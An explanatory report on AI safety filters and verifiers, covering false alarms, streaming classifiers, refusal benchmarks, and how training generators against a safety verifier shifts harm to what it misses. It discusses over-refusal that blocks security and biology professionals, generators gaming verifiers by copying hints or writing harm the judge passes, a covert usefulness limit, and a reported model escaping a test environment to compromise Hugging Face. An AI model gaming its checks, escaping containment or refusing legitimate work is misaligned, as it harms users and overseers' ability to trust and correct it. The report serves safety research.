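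Anthropic at first handled work on developing frontier language models, such as infrastructure for training them, differently from other categories. When the system detected such work, it covertly limited how useful Fable was for it, without switching to Opus or showing a notice, as Silicon Canals reported. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic dropped the policy, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's help page now lists this category among those with a visible hand-over. Hidden limits make false alarms much harder to correct, because a researcher who gets poor code without a notice may blame the model or her own instructions and has no reason to report a mistaken flag.

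### Wide margins and quick corrections

Many of Fable's false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, which amounts to setting a low threshold. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Later in June, after outside researchers reported a gap in the cybersecurity filter, the company trained a new classifier to close it. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

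Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that beneficial and dangerous research can look alike. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so the company launched with a crude one. It later rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August 2026 update cut the number of biology queries handed to an Opus model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

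That is a large correction to make in several weeks without retraining the generator. But the 85% counts all biology hand-overs, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the remaining flags. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the update. Without those rates, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the classifier becoming more lenient rather than more accurate.

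### Judging an answer while it is being written

Most chatbots show an answer as the generator writes it. An ordinary classifier needs the complete text, so the service must either show the answer at once and perhaps withdraw it later, or make every user wait until the answer is complete. A streaming filter judges the answer while the generator is still writing it.

Qwen3Guard-Stream does this with two small classification layers on top of a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the request when it ends, and the other labels each token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. Because one odd token could cause a false alarm, the filter acts only when two tokens in a row are labelled controversial or unsafe.

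To train it, the Qwen Team needed to know where the harm begins in each harmful answer, which ordinary labels don't record. The team cut each answer off after every token and had several language models finish it. If the full-text Qwen3Guard rated at least 85% of the finished versions unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the start of the harm. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then judged the unfinished text on its own, because language models may turn a harmless opening into something harmful. For example, "Dear customer", written in reply to a request for a scam, will probably lead to a scam but isn't harmful yet. The team marked the harm as starting at the first token that both checks flagged, and gave every later token the same label as the whole answer.

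The streaming filter therefore learns partly from the verdicts of the full-text verifier that the Qwen Team used as a reward. Harm that the verifier misses will probably go unmarked in the filter's training data, so the filter may miss it too.

Judging unfinished text lowers average F1 on English answers by two to three points, from 83.7% to 81.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 82.0% to 79.2% for the smallest version. The smallest version drops much further on a multilingual set of requests, from 74.8% to 64.4%, so an operator who serves many languages should be wary of using it.

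The team also measured how quickly the filter reacts. Human annotators read 813 answers and marked the first sentence in which each became unsafe or controversial. The filter's first flag fell in that sentence in 86.0% of cases. In a set of 569 outputs that included the model's reasoning, the filter detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. The team doesn't make clear whether it counted those tokens from the start of the output or from the start of the harmful part.

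If the service shows each token immediately, even a flag in the right sentence comes after the user has read the start of that sentence and everything before it. That may be acceptable for the scam email, since the opening of a fake bank message is of little use without the rest, but not for a private home address, where the first few words are enough to cause harm. A flag that comes 128 tokens late lets through roughly 100 English words, enough for a complete short scam. A slow flag matters less in hidden reasoning, because the service can still stop the output before the visible answer begins. The service can also hold back the newest tokens until the filter has caught up, but holding back 128 tokens at 50 tokens a second would delay the answer by about two and a half seconds.

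Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), built a filter that counts suspicious tokens over the whole answer so far. It gives each token $j$ a score $c_j$ and stops the answer at token $i$ when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbf{1}(c_j \ge \theta) \ge k$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold for a single token, and the filter acts once $k$ tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have exceeded it. A larger $k$ lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate, and the user sees more of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

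During training, a second component predicts whether the complete answer is harmful, which teaches the filter to anticipate where an unfinished answer is going. The training program penalises disagreement between the two predictions with the term

$$-\log(1 - h + h\,t)$$

where $h$ is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and $t$ is the highest score of any single token. If $h$ is 0.9 and $t$ is only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If $t$ rises to 0.9, it drops to 0.09. The second component is no longer needed once training ends, so it adds nothing to the running cost.

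The filter reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 95% after reading only the first 18% of an answer on average, or 36 words of a 200-word email. The filter presumably stops early only on harmful answers, because it can't clear a harmless answer until the answer ends. Early detection was also fairly easy on the test answers, because they came from the same collection as the training data and the harmful words were spread about evenly through them, so the signs of harm usually appeared near the start. The filter would take much longer to catch an answer that turns harmful in its last paragraph.

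The same experiments show why a developer shouldn't simply run an ordinary classifier on unfinished text. Li and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to classify complete answers, and on these it had a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. When it checked answers as they grew, the false-alarm rate tripled to 9.3%, while the miss rate only fell from 4.1% to 3.5%. False alarms probably rose because each extra check on a harmless answer is another chance for a mistake, and a single mistake is enough to stop the answer.

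### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. If the filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it also flags about 3,800 harmless exchanges, so about 2% of its flags are correct. Lowering the rate to 0.05% reduces the false alarms to about 500 and raises the share of correct flags to about 16%. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters trained from written rules, have false-alarm rates in roughly this range.

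In general, if $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

When harm is this rare, $f$ affects the share of flags that are correct far more than $m$ does. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95 would raise that share only from 2.4% to 2.6%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

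Benchmarks obscure this problem because a far larger share of their content is harmful than in real traffic. In Li and colleagues' tests, where nearly half the answers were harmful, 89% of the flags ModernBERT raised on answers still being generated were correct. The table applies the error rates from those tests to the million exchanges and shows the results alongside those for the two hypothetical filters.

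| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, higher false-alarm rate | 5% | 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2% |
| Invented, lower false-alarm rate | 5% | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 47% | 0.06% | 53 | 600 | 8% |
| ModernBERT on growing answers | 3.5% | 9.3% | 96 | 93,000 | 0.1% |

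ModernBERT has a macro F1 of 93% in those tests, compared with 77% for OpenAI's service, but ModernBERT would be unusable as a filter for ordinary traffic. A developer who chose it for its F1 score could end up interrupting nearly one in ten harmless conversations, though error rates on real traffic would differ from those in the tests. OpenAI's service would interrupt few harmless conversations, but it would miss almost half of the harmful content.

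These numbers also limit what a service can reasonably do after a flag. If 2% of flags are correct, suspending every flagged account would punish about 40 innocent people for each guilty one. Sending flagged requests to a slightly weaker model does much less damage. So does a cascade, which sends them to a second verifier that uses more compute.

A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate can still be very unfair to particular users. Suppose 1% of the million exchanges concern computer security, and all 3,800 false alarms fall on them. Then the filter wrongly stops 38% of the security exchanges, though the developer sees an overall rate of only 0.38%.

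### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

When a request fails, the user may not know whether the generator refused it or the provider's filter blocked the response. The difference matters to the developer because retraining the generator or loosening the filter helps only if that component caused the failure.

*Toward a safer future*, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduces a Safety Index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. The company tested closed models through their developers' services and ran open models itself without any safety classifiers. An open model's score therefore reflects only its training, but a closed model's score can also reflect its developer's filter.

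This set-up suits the company's aim of simulating what a motivated person could get from each model. But a closed model may score higher than an open one because of its filter rather than better safety training. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, so it is a poor measure of how often a filter blocks professionals whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

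*RefusalBench* provides more direct evidence on the role of filters. It sent identical biology research prompts to 19 models in May 2026, before Fable 5's release, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere. For example, if other services refused 10% of a set of prompts, Anthropic's would refuse about 70%. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 times when the analysis allows for the small number of models.

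Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy code. The researchers conclude that the effect comes more from the access path (the service around the model) than from the model's weights. The shared code is good evidence that a filter produced most of the refusals, but running the same weights without the filter would be a stronger test.

A high refusal rate on dangerous prompts also doesn't show that a model can tell them from harmless ones. Nine of the models in *RefusalBench* refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Among those nine, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. A model can evidently refuse clearly dangerous requests without turning away most legitimate biologists.

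Scores for filtered models also go out of date quickly, so a published refusal rate should include a date as well as a model name. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, a test of Fable 5 with its classifiers describes a system that Anthropic can retune at any time, and removing the classifiers leaves a model that the public can't use. The 85% drop in biology hand-overs two months after launch is an example of how quickly scores can change.

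### Security professionals and verified access

Security professionals complained about Fable 5 almost immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a hand-over, although writing secure code is good practice. He thought the filter was "keyword based". Anthropic describes its classifiers as separate AI systems, but a classifier with a very wide safety margin could easily look like a keyword list to someone who often triggers it.

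A Chinese account, cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), adds that Fable refused even to help read a blog post and that another researcher triggered the filter by asking for a code review. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Despite the complaint about secure code, Suiche preferred a filter that starts strict and loosens over time to one that starts too loose.

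Bianco (2026) raises a broader objection in *The safety penalty*, written for the security group Cisco Talos. When a model refuses to analyse malicious software, a defender has to do the work by hand, and there may be no time for that during an attack. Attackers can choose an open model with fewer restrictions. Bianco's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the company's systems. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so staff lost time switching to an open model, GLM-5.2. Most organisations couldn't have made that switch at short notice. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready.

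The example shows that refusals can hurt defenders, but Bianco doesn't establish whether a filter or the model's own training caused this one. The general argument also depends on how far restricted models are ahead of open ones. If an open model is nearly as good, as Bianco believes, a filter on the closed model hinders defenders and hardly slows attackers. But if the closed model has abilities that no open model has, the filter keeps them from attackers for a while. Anthropic's case for Fable 5 depends on such a lead. It designed the filters to withhold abilities that only its strongest models had, and it judged that a general release was worth frustrating legitimate users.

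Developers have also responded by giving verified users more access. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, approved security professionals can use Opus models with fewer restrictions. A similar programme covers the life sciences, and OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber. Selected organisations can also use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted. Anthropic can offer both versions because the restrictions are in the filter. If it had trained the generator to refuse the restricted requests, approved users would have needed a different set of weights.

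A flagged question about exploiting a software flaw is also more likely to be legitimate when it comes from a vetted security company, so a higher blocking threshold for that company lets through less harm than the same threshold would for the public. But users have to apply for verification and wait for approval, so it does little to help a company facing its first serious attack or a programmer who wants secure code but doesn't think of it as security work.

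## What a second use of the same verifier adds

If training against a verifier succeeds completely, filtering the generator's outputs with the same verifier removes nothing, because the only harmful outputs left are ones the verifier passes. The filter helps when training stopped early and on requests that training didn't cover. A different verifier can catch some of the remaining harmful outputs, and it catches more when the two verifiers share fewer misses.

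### Why full training and filtering give the same result

In the earlier bank email example, a filter that kept resampling still let the scam through in 8.5% of requests. Training the generator fully against that verifier would also leave the scam in 8.5% of answers. To see why, let $V(y)$ be 1 if the verifier passes response $y$ and 0 if it flags it. With this reward, the optimal generator under the KL penalty, described earlier, is

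$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that this is the optimum, take logarithms, which gives $V(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the training objective $J$, the average reward minus the KL penalty, gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

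$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible generator is $\pi_\beta$.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, flagged outputs vanish, while passing outputs keep their original proportions to one another. If a share $A$ of the original outputs pass, each passing output ends up with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/A$. A filter that discards flagged outputs and samples again gives the same probability, because it may accept $y$ on the first attempt or on any later one:

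$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[1 + (1-A) + (1-A)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{A}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes training and filtering as two ways to approximate the same target distribution. Training searches for weights that reproduce the target, while filtering draws samples from it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for pass-or-fail verifiers, separately for each prompt, in the limit as $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, goes to zero. The equivalence also holds for $\beta$ above zero. *Q-Probe* (2024) samples many responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of the chosen response converges to the KL-penalised optimum without any change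 to the generator's weights.

Without a penalty, a generator that repeats a single refusal scores as well as one that keeps its full range of harmless answers, because both always pass. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that, if every update is exact, training on a pass-or-fail reward still converges to the always-passing generator closest to its starting point. Real updates are not exact, so developers who drop the penalty can't fully rely on this result.

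### A second check after full training

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the verifier misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It passes 100 harmful outputs and 8,820 harmless ones, so 1.12% of what it passes is harmful. A generator fully trained against this verifier produces harmful outputs at the same rate, and using the verifier again as a filter would catch none of them.

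More computing power doesn't help either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied services that resample programs until one passes a set of tests, and pointed out that extra attempts can't lower the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

The table shows what different filters would do with 10,000 outputs from the fully trained generator. Each filter misses 10% of the original generator's harmful outputs. The two new verifiers also wrongly flag 2% of the harmless outputs that the training verifier passes.

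| Filter | Harmful outputs shown | Share of all outputs | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the training verifier again | 112 | 1.12% | 0 |
| New verifier that shares half the misses | 56 | 0.56% | 198 |
| New verifier with independent errors | 11 | 0.11% | 198 |

The second verifier's miss rate on outputs that the first wrongly passed matters more than its overall miss rate. The rate on those outputs is 100% for an identical verifier, 50% for one that shares half the misses and 10% for an independent one. Full independence is unlikely. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. The new verifier also blocks harmless answers that the generator had learned to give. Even with independent errors, about two in three of the outputs it flagged would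 be harmless.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to answer questions with the help of web searches. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer 68% of the time. Training the generator against that reward model gave a smaller gain, with its answers preferred 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone. One explanation the researchers offer is that both methods optimise the same reward model. Training had also made the answers less varied, which leaves selection less to choose from.

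Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, took a generator trained with a reward from one model and used a different model to select among its images. A single image from the trained generator matched its prompt 68.0% of the time. When the second model picked the best of 16 images, its pick matched 77.8% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the change of verifier caused their results to differ, and neither is about safety.

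### A second check after partial training

Real training stops before flagged outputs disappear. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that pass at any $\beta$:

$$\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{A\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - A}$$

Here $A$ is 0.892. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.4 and the formula gives 98.4%, so the filter flags 1.6% of outputs. The other rows of the table use the same method.

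| $\beta$ | Flagged by the filter | Harmful before the filter | Harmful among outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8% | 10.0% | 1.12% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.63% | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.45% | 1.12% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.12% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 1.12% | 1.12% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the same filter cuts the harmful share by more than half. The last column never changes, because training makes all passing outputs more likely by the same factor, whether harmful or harmless. In this idealised case, training therefore doesn't make a filtered service safer, but it reduces the share of outputs the filter rejects from 10.8% to 1.6%.

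Developers who leave out the KL penalty can still use the table as a rough guide. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the original generator, so $\beta$ can stand for how far training went.

The filter matters more for requests unlike those in training. Suppose training didn't change how the generator answers a fifth of live requests, and it still gives harmful answers to 10% of them. Even if training was complete for the rest, 2.9% of all outputs are harmful before filtering. The filter brings this back down to about 1.1% if it is as accurate on the unfamiliar requests. It may not be if its own training data also lacked them.

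### How real training departs from the arithmetic

The calculations assume that the verifier's errors are fixed. Its verdict on any particular output is fixed, but its miss rate is an average over the harmful outputs a generator writes, and training changes which outputs those are. Even in the ideal case, the miss rate rises from 10% to 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and reaches 100% when training is complete. A miss rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well the filter will work afterwards.

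A more capable generator may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In Iyengar's data on programming problems, a basic set of tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Reward models used to check answers to mathematics problems also passed a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong answers at a fixed threshold, but this difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator. If harmful outputs behave the same way, the share that gets through will be higher than 1.1% until the developer measures the errors again.

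The calculations also assume that the optimiser finds exactly $\pi_\beta$. Dymetman trained a tiny generator that couldn't represent the filtered distribution, using weaker and weaker penalties. Nine sequences passed the verifier, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the generator put 97% of its probability on one of them. In a safety setting, the effect on harm would depend on which output gets most of the probability. Harm would fall below 1.1% if that output were a refusal, as with the Qwen model trained only on safety, but would rise if it were a harmful output that the verifier misses.

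In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when wrong answers that pass the verifier become a larger share of passing answers. All answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes correct answers more likely also affects the probability of wrong ones, and may raise it by a larger or smaller amount. A second effect always favours the wrong answers, because they contribute more to the update the more common they are among passing answers.

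In one experiment, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model first learned from examples in which correct answers and undetected errors were equally common, so ideal training would have left about half of the passing answers correct. After the actual training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of answers were correct.

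Real training can also do better than the formula predicts. Bhatnagar calculates that the trained image model would have been right 61.5% of the time if training had multiplied the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. It was actually right 68.0% of the time, with the largest gains on prompts where the original model did badly.

The equivalence also depends on a pass-or-fail reward. If the reward is the verifier's raw score, stronger training keeps favouring the highest-scoring outputs, even when others would also pass the filter. Small errors in the score can then have a large effect. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing each next token: reweighting tokens exponentially by score and filtering them with a hard threshold. If scores can be wrong by up to 0.05, their bound implies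 that exponential reweighting can misplace up to 5% of the probability at $\beta = 0.5$, and up to 46% at $\beta = 0.05$. With a hard threshold, such errors matter only for tokens whose scores are close to it.

The 1.1% figure is based on every request being equally likely to get a harmful answer. Suppose instead that all the harmful answers come from a fifth of requests, and that half the answers to those requests are harmful. The overall rate is still 10%, but full training or unlimited resampling now leaves 1.9% of answers harmful, because for the risky requests a larger share of the answers that pass the verifier are harmful ones it missed. A filter that blocks flagged answers without resampling avoids this increase. It shows a harmful answer to 1% of requests however the harm is distributed, but it leaves more of the risky requests unanswered.

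### When helpfulness favours the missed harm

A helpfulness reward, added to limit over-refusal, can favour harmful outputs that the verifier misses. A helpfulness model may score a scam email above a warning about scams, because the person who asked for the email will find it more useful. If harmful outputs that the verifier misses score one point higher for helpfulness than harmless ones, then at $\beta = 0.5$ this multiplies their weight by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

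If the penalty for flagged outputs is large enough to eliminate them, the harmful share becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 7.39}{0.01 \times 7.39 + 0.882} \approx 7.7\%$$

The same filter passes all of the trained generator's harmful outputs, so 7.7% of the outputs shown are harmful. If the developer had filtered the original generator without training it, only 1.1% would have been harmful. Filtering the trained generator with an independent verifier would reduce the 7.7% to about 0.8%, as long as that verifier still missed only 10% of the harmful outputs.

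The Qwen Team's hybrid reward could have the same effect, since harm that the guard misses keeps its full helpfulness score. The harmful share is very sensitive to the size of the advantage, returning to its original 10% at 1.14 points and reaching 38% at 2 points. Stronger optimisation also increases the harmful share. At $\beta = 0.1$ and an advantage of one point, almost all of the ideal generator's output would be harm that the guard misses.

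The effect can also reduce the share of harmful outputs. If the harmful outputs that pass the verifier are mostly vague or clumsy, and score one point lower on helpfulness than harmless ones, their share at $\beta = 0.5$ falls to 0.15%. A developer can find out which case applies by having people label a sample of passing outputs and comparing the helpfulness scores of the harmful and harmless ones.

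### The case for reuse

A generator trained on its own filter rarely writes anything that the filter blocks. In the example, training to $\beta = 0.5$ cuts the share of outputs blocked from 10.8% to 1.6%, and blocked harmless outputs fall from 1.8% to 0.3%. Boundary Guidance is a training method designed to produce this kind of fit between a generator and its filter.

Reuse also gives users a more consistent policy. If training rewards an explanation of how phishing works but a separate filter blocks it, users get neither the explanation nor a refusal written for their request. The developer also has only one set of labels and one written policy to maintain, and can correct a mistake for both uses at once. Until the developer retrains the generator, the corrected filter differs slightly from the verifier used in training, so it can catch some of the harmful text that the old version taught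 the generator to write.

The reused filter can also catch harmful outputs that the model produces in response to unfamiliar requests or after later updates weaken its safety training. These are good reasons to keep the filter running, but a developer shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if the checks were independent. Two independent checks with 10% miss rates would together miss 1% of harmful outputs, while two identical ones would miss 10%.

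### The case against reuse

The strongest objection is that, after training, a reused filter raises few flags whether the generator has become harmless or has learned to write harm that the filter misses. This concern led the Qwen Team to test its models with other verifiers. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for training. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so no analysis of the training records can tell the two cases apart. The same reasoning applies to the log of a filter that uses the same verifier.

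Information from outside the verifier can solve this problem. In the digit experiment, adding a correction based on the true labels of a random quarter of accepted answers raised the share of correct answers on test prompts from 2.2% to 95.2%. A verifier held out of training can provide similar information more cheaply, though its labels are less reliable.

An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes a related argument about tests for whether a whole model is misaligned. A test that works well for selection can stop working once there is a reward for passing it. For example, if you ask passers-by to translate a French phrase and pick the first who can, you will probably find a French speaker. But if you put up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French, people who don't speak French will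 look up the translation.

This seems to contradict the equivalence between training on a verifier and selecting with it. The equivalence holds only if training preserves the original proportions among passing outputs. Training that teaches the generator new ways to pass, such as copying a hint, is more like the poster. The post also concedes that selection with a weak test achieves little. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, about 2% of those that pass are aligned.

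A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a strict division between measures for training and measures for checking. Almost any training objective contains some signal about alignment, and some signals are more useful in training while others are better held in reserve. The choice of what to leave out of training affects how well a developer can measure the result and how much retraining will cost. A developer deciding whether to train on a safety verifier therefore has to weigh the harm that training would remove against the independent evidence that would be lost. A developer with several verifiers that make different mistakes can train on one and keep another in reserve, but a developer with a single verifier has to give up one of these benefits or pay for human labels.

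## How training moves harm to where the verifier is blind

In the previous section's idealised example, full training removed all the harm that the verifier catches and left the amount it misses about the same. In real training, the amount of missed harm can fall or rise, and the form of the reward seems to affect which happens. Lee and colleagues made the most detailed measurements for a safety verifier in their study of Jev, tracking missed harm through 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

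### The confidence gate and the two generators

Jev returns a probability $p$ that a response is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and the researchers trust a verdict on its own only if the confidence is at least 0.93, a cut-off called the gate. When $p$ lies between 0.07 and 0.93, a cascade can send the response to a stronger judge. A harmful response with $p$ of 0.07 or less passes without a second check and is called a confident miss. The gate was set at 0.93 because this was the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples.

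Jev easily meets that standard. In the test against human labels described earlier, its 30 confident errors were 2.3% of the roughly 1,300 verdicts that cleared the gate. But all 30 were harmful responses that Jev judged safe, so it passed one in nine harmful responses without a second check. When Jev supplies the reward, those responses receive nearly the maximum reward.

Lee and colleagues trained two generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful requests and the rest were borderline or ordinary. The basic reward was $1-p$ on harmful prompts. On the others, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, which discourages over-refusal.

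The researchers also tried several variants. One turned Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward, 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Another added a helpfulness score on borderline and ordinary prompts. A third replaced Jev with WildGuard. Two more used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as a second judge, one for uncertain cases and the other for every response to a harmful prompt. Each variant had two runs with different random seeds, and the yes-or-no version ran only on Llama.

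### Concentration and escape

To find harm that Jev missed, the researchers had two other models judge the rollouts without affecting the reward. These reference judges were an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Suppose that $N$ responses to harmful prompts include $H$ harmful ones, of which $M$ are confident misses. Then

$$\frac{M}{N} = \frac{H}{N} \times \frac{M}{H}$$

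The left side is the amount of confidently missed harm, and $M/H$ is its share of all harm. Lee and colleagues call it "concentration" when the share rises during training while the amount falls, and "escape" when the amount rises by more than chance would explain. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 of four Llama runs, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share confidently missed | Amount confidently missed |
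|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes-or-no, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes-or-no, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The second and fourth rows end with similar shares, but the amount of harm that the gate lets through fell in the second and nearly doubled in the fourth. The share alone is therefore misleading, and so is the total harm rate, which fell by about a third in the fourth row.

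Eleven runs in the study used Jev's probability as the reward, including those with the helpfulness score. The amount of confidently missed harm fell in all 11 according to Qwen3Guard, and in 10 according to gpt-oss. The fall measured with Qwen3Guard was statistically clear in seven runs, which pass the researchers' test. In the other four it could be due to chance, so under the protocol they go to human annotators.

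These results are better than the idealised arithmetic predicts, probably because a generator that learns to refuse the harmful requests Jev flags also starts to refuse some that Jev would have let through.

### Why the yes-or-no reward did worse

Escape occurred in both runs with the yes-or-no reward, even though the probability reward used the same judge. The difference may come from how each reward treats harmful outputs that the judge confidently scores as safe. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has seven refusals, each with a harm probability of 0.01, and one scam email that Jev mistakenly scores at 0.05. The yes-or-no reward gives all eight a 1, so the generator learns nothing from the group. The probability reward gives each refusal 0.99 and the scam 0.95. After GRPO divides by the group's spread, the scam's advantage is −2.65 and each refusal's is +0.38, so training still makes the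 scam less likely.

This division can turn small random differences between scores into a training signal, which looked like a weakness earlier. Here, it helps if missed harm tends to score slightly worse than a refusal. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that 92% of groups for harmful prompts carried no signal under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the basic probability reward.

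They also point out that the groups that carried a signal had a much larger spread of rewards under the yes-or-no version, about 0.41 against 0.06. This explains escape less convincingly, because GRPO divides by the spread.

Confidently missed harm rose mainly on medical and mental-health prompts, by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. On all other prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. The researchers split the prompts this way after seeing the results, and gpt-oss detected no clear change on the health prompts, so the difference is more of a lead for further work than a finding.

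A probability reward doesn't guarantee safety with every judge. When WildGuard supplied the probability, the amount of missed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but according to gpt-oss's labels it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Only the first rise was statistically clear. Most of the responses that caused it began with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway. Qwen3Guard labelled just 18 of 310 such responses late in training unsafe, so a developer who used only Qwen3Guard as a reference would have missed the problem.

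### Other judges miss the same harm

Lee and colleagues compared Jev with two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, after setting each one's gate to send 19.4% of responses to a stronger judge. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses and WildGuard missed 12.4%. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently missed, Llama-Guard-3 also confidently missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, those numbers would be about 3 and 4. The overlap is close to the half-shared case in the previous section's table.

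Large general-purpose models also miss much of what Jev misses. Human annotators confirmed 10 confident misses in a sample of rollouts, and gpt-4o-mini caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught the same one. On responses that had cleared the gate, gpt-4o-mini gave the same verdict as Jev at least 97% of the time. Removing the gate and sending every response to gpt-4o-mini would therefore have added little protection against this kind of miss.

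The second judge was more useful on uncertain cases, where gpt-4o-mini caught 7 of 9 harmful responses but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. Using gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases during training made Llama refuse more harmless requests, with no clear gain in safety. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, though nobody trained a generator with it.

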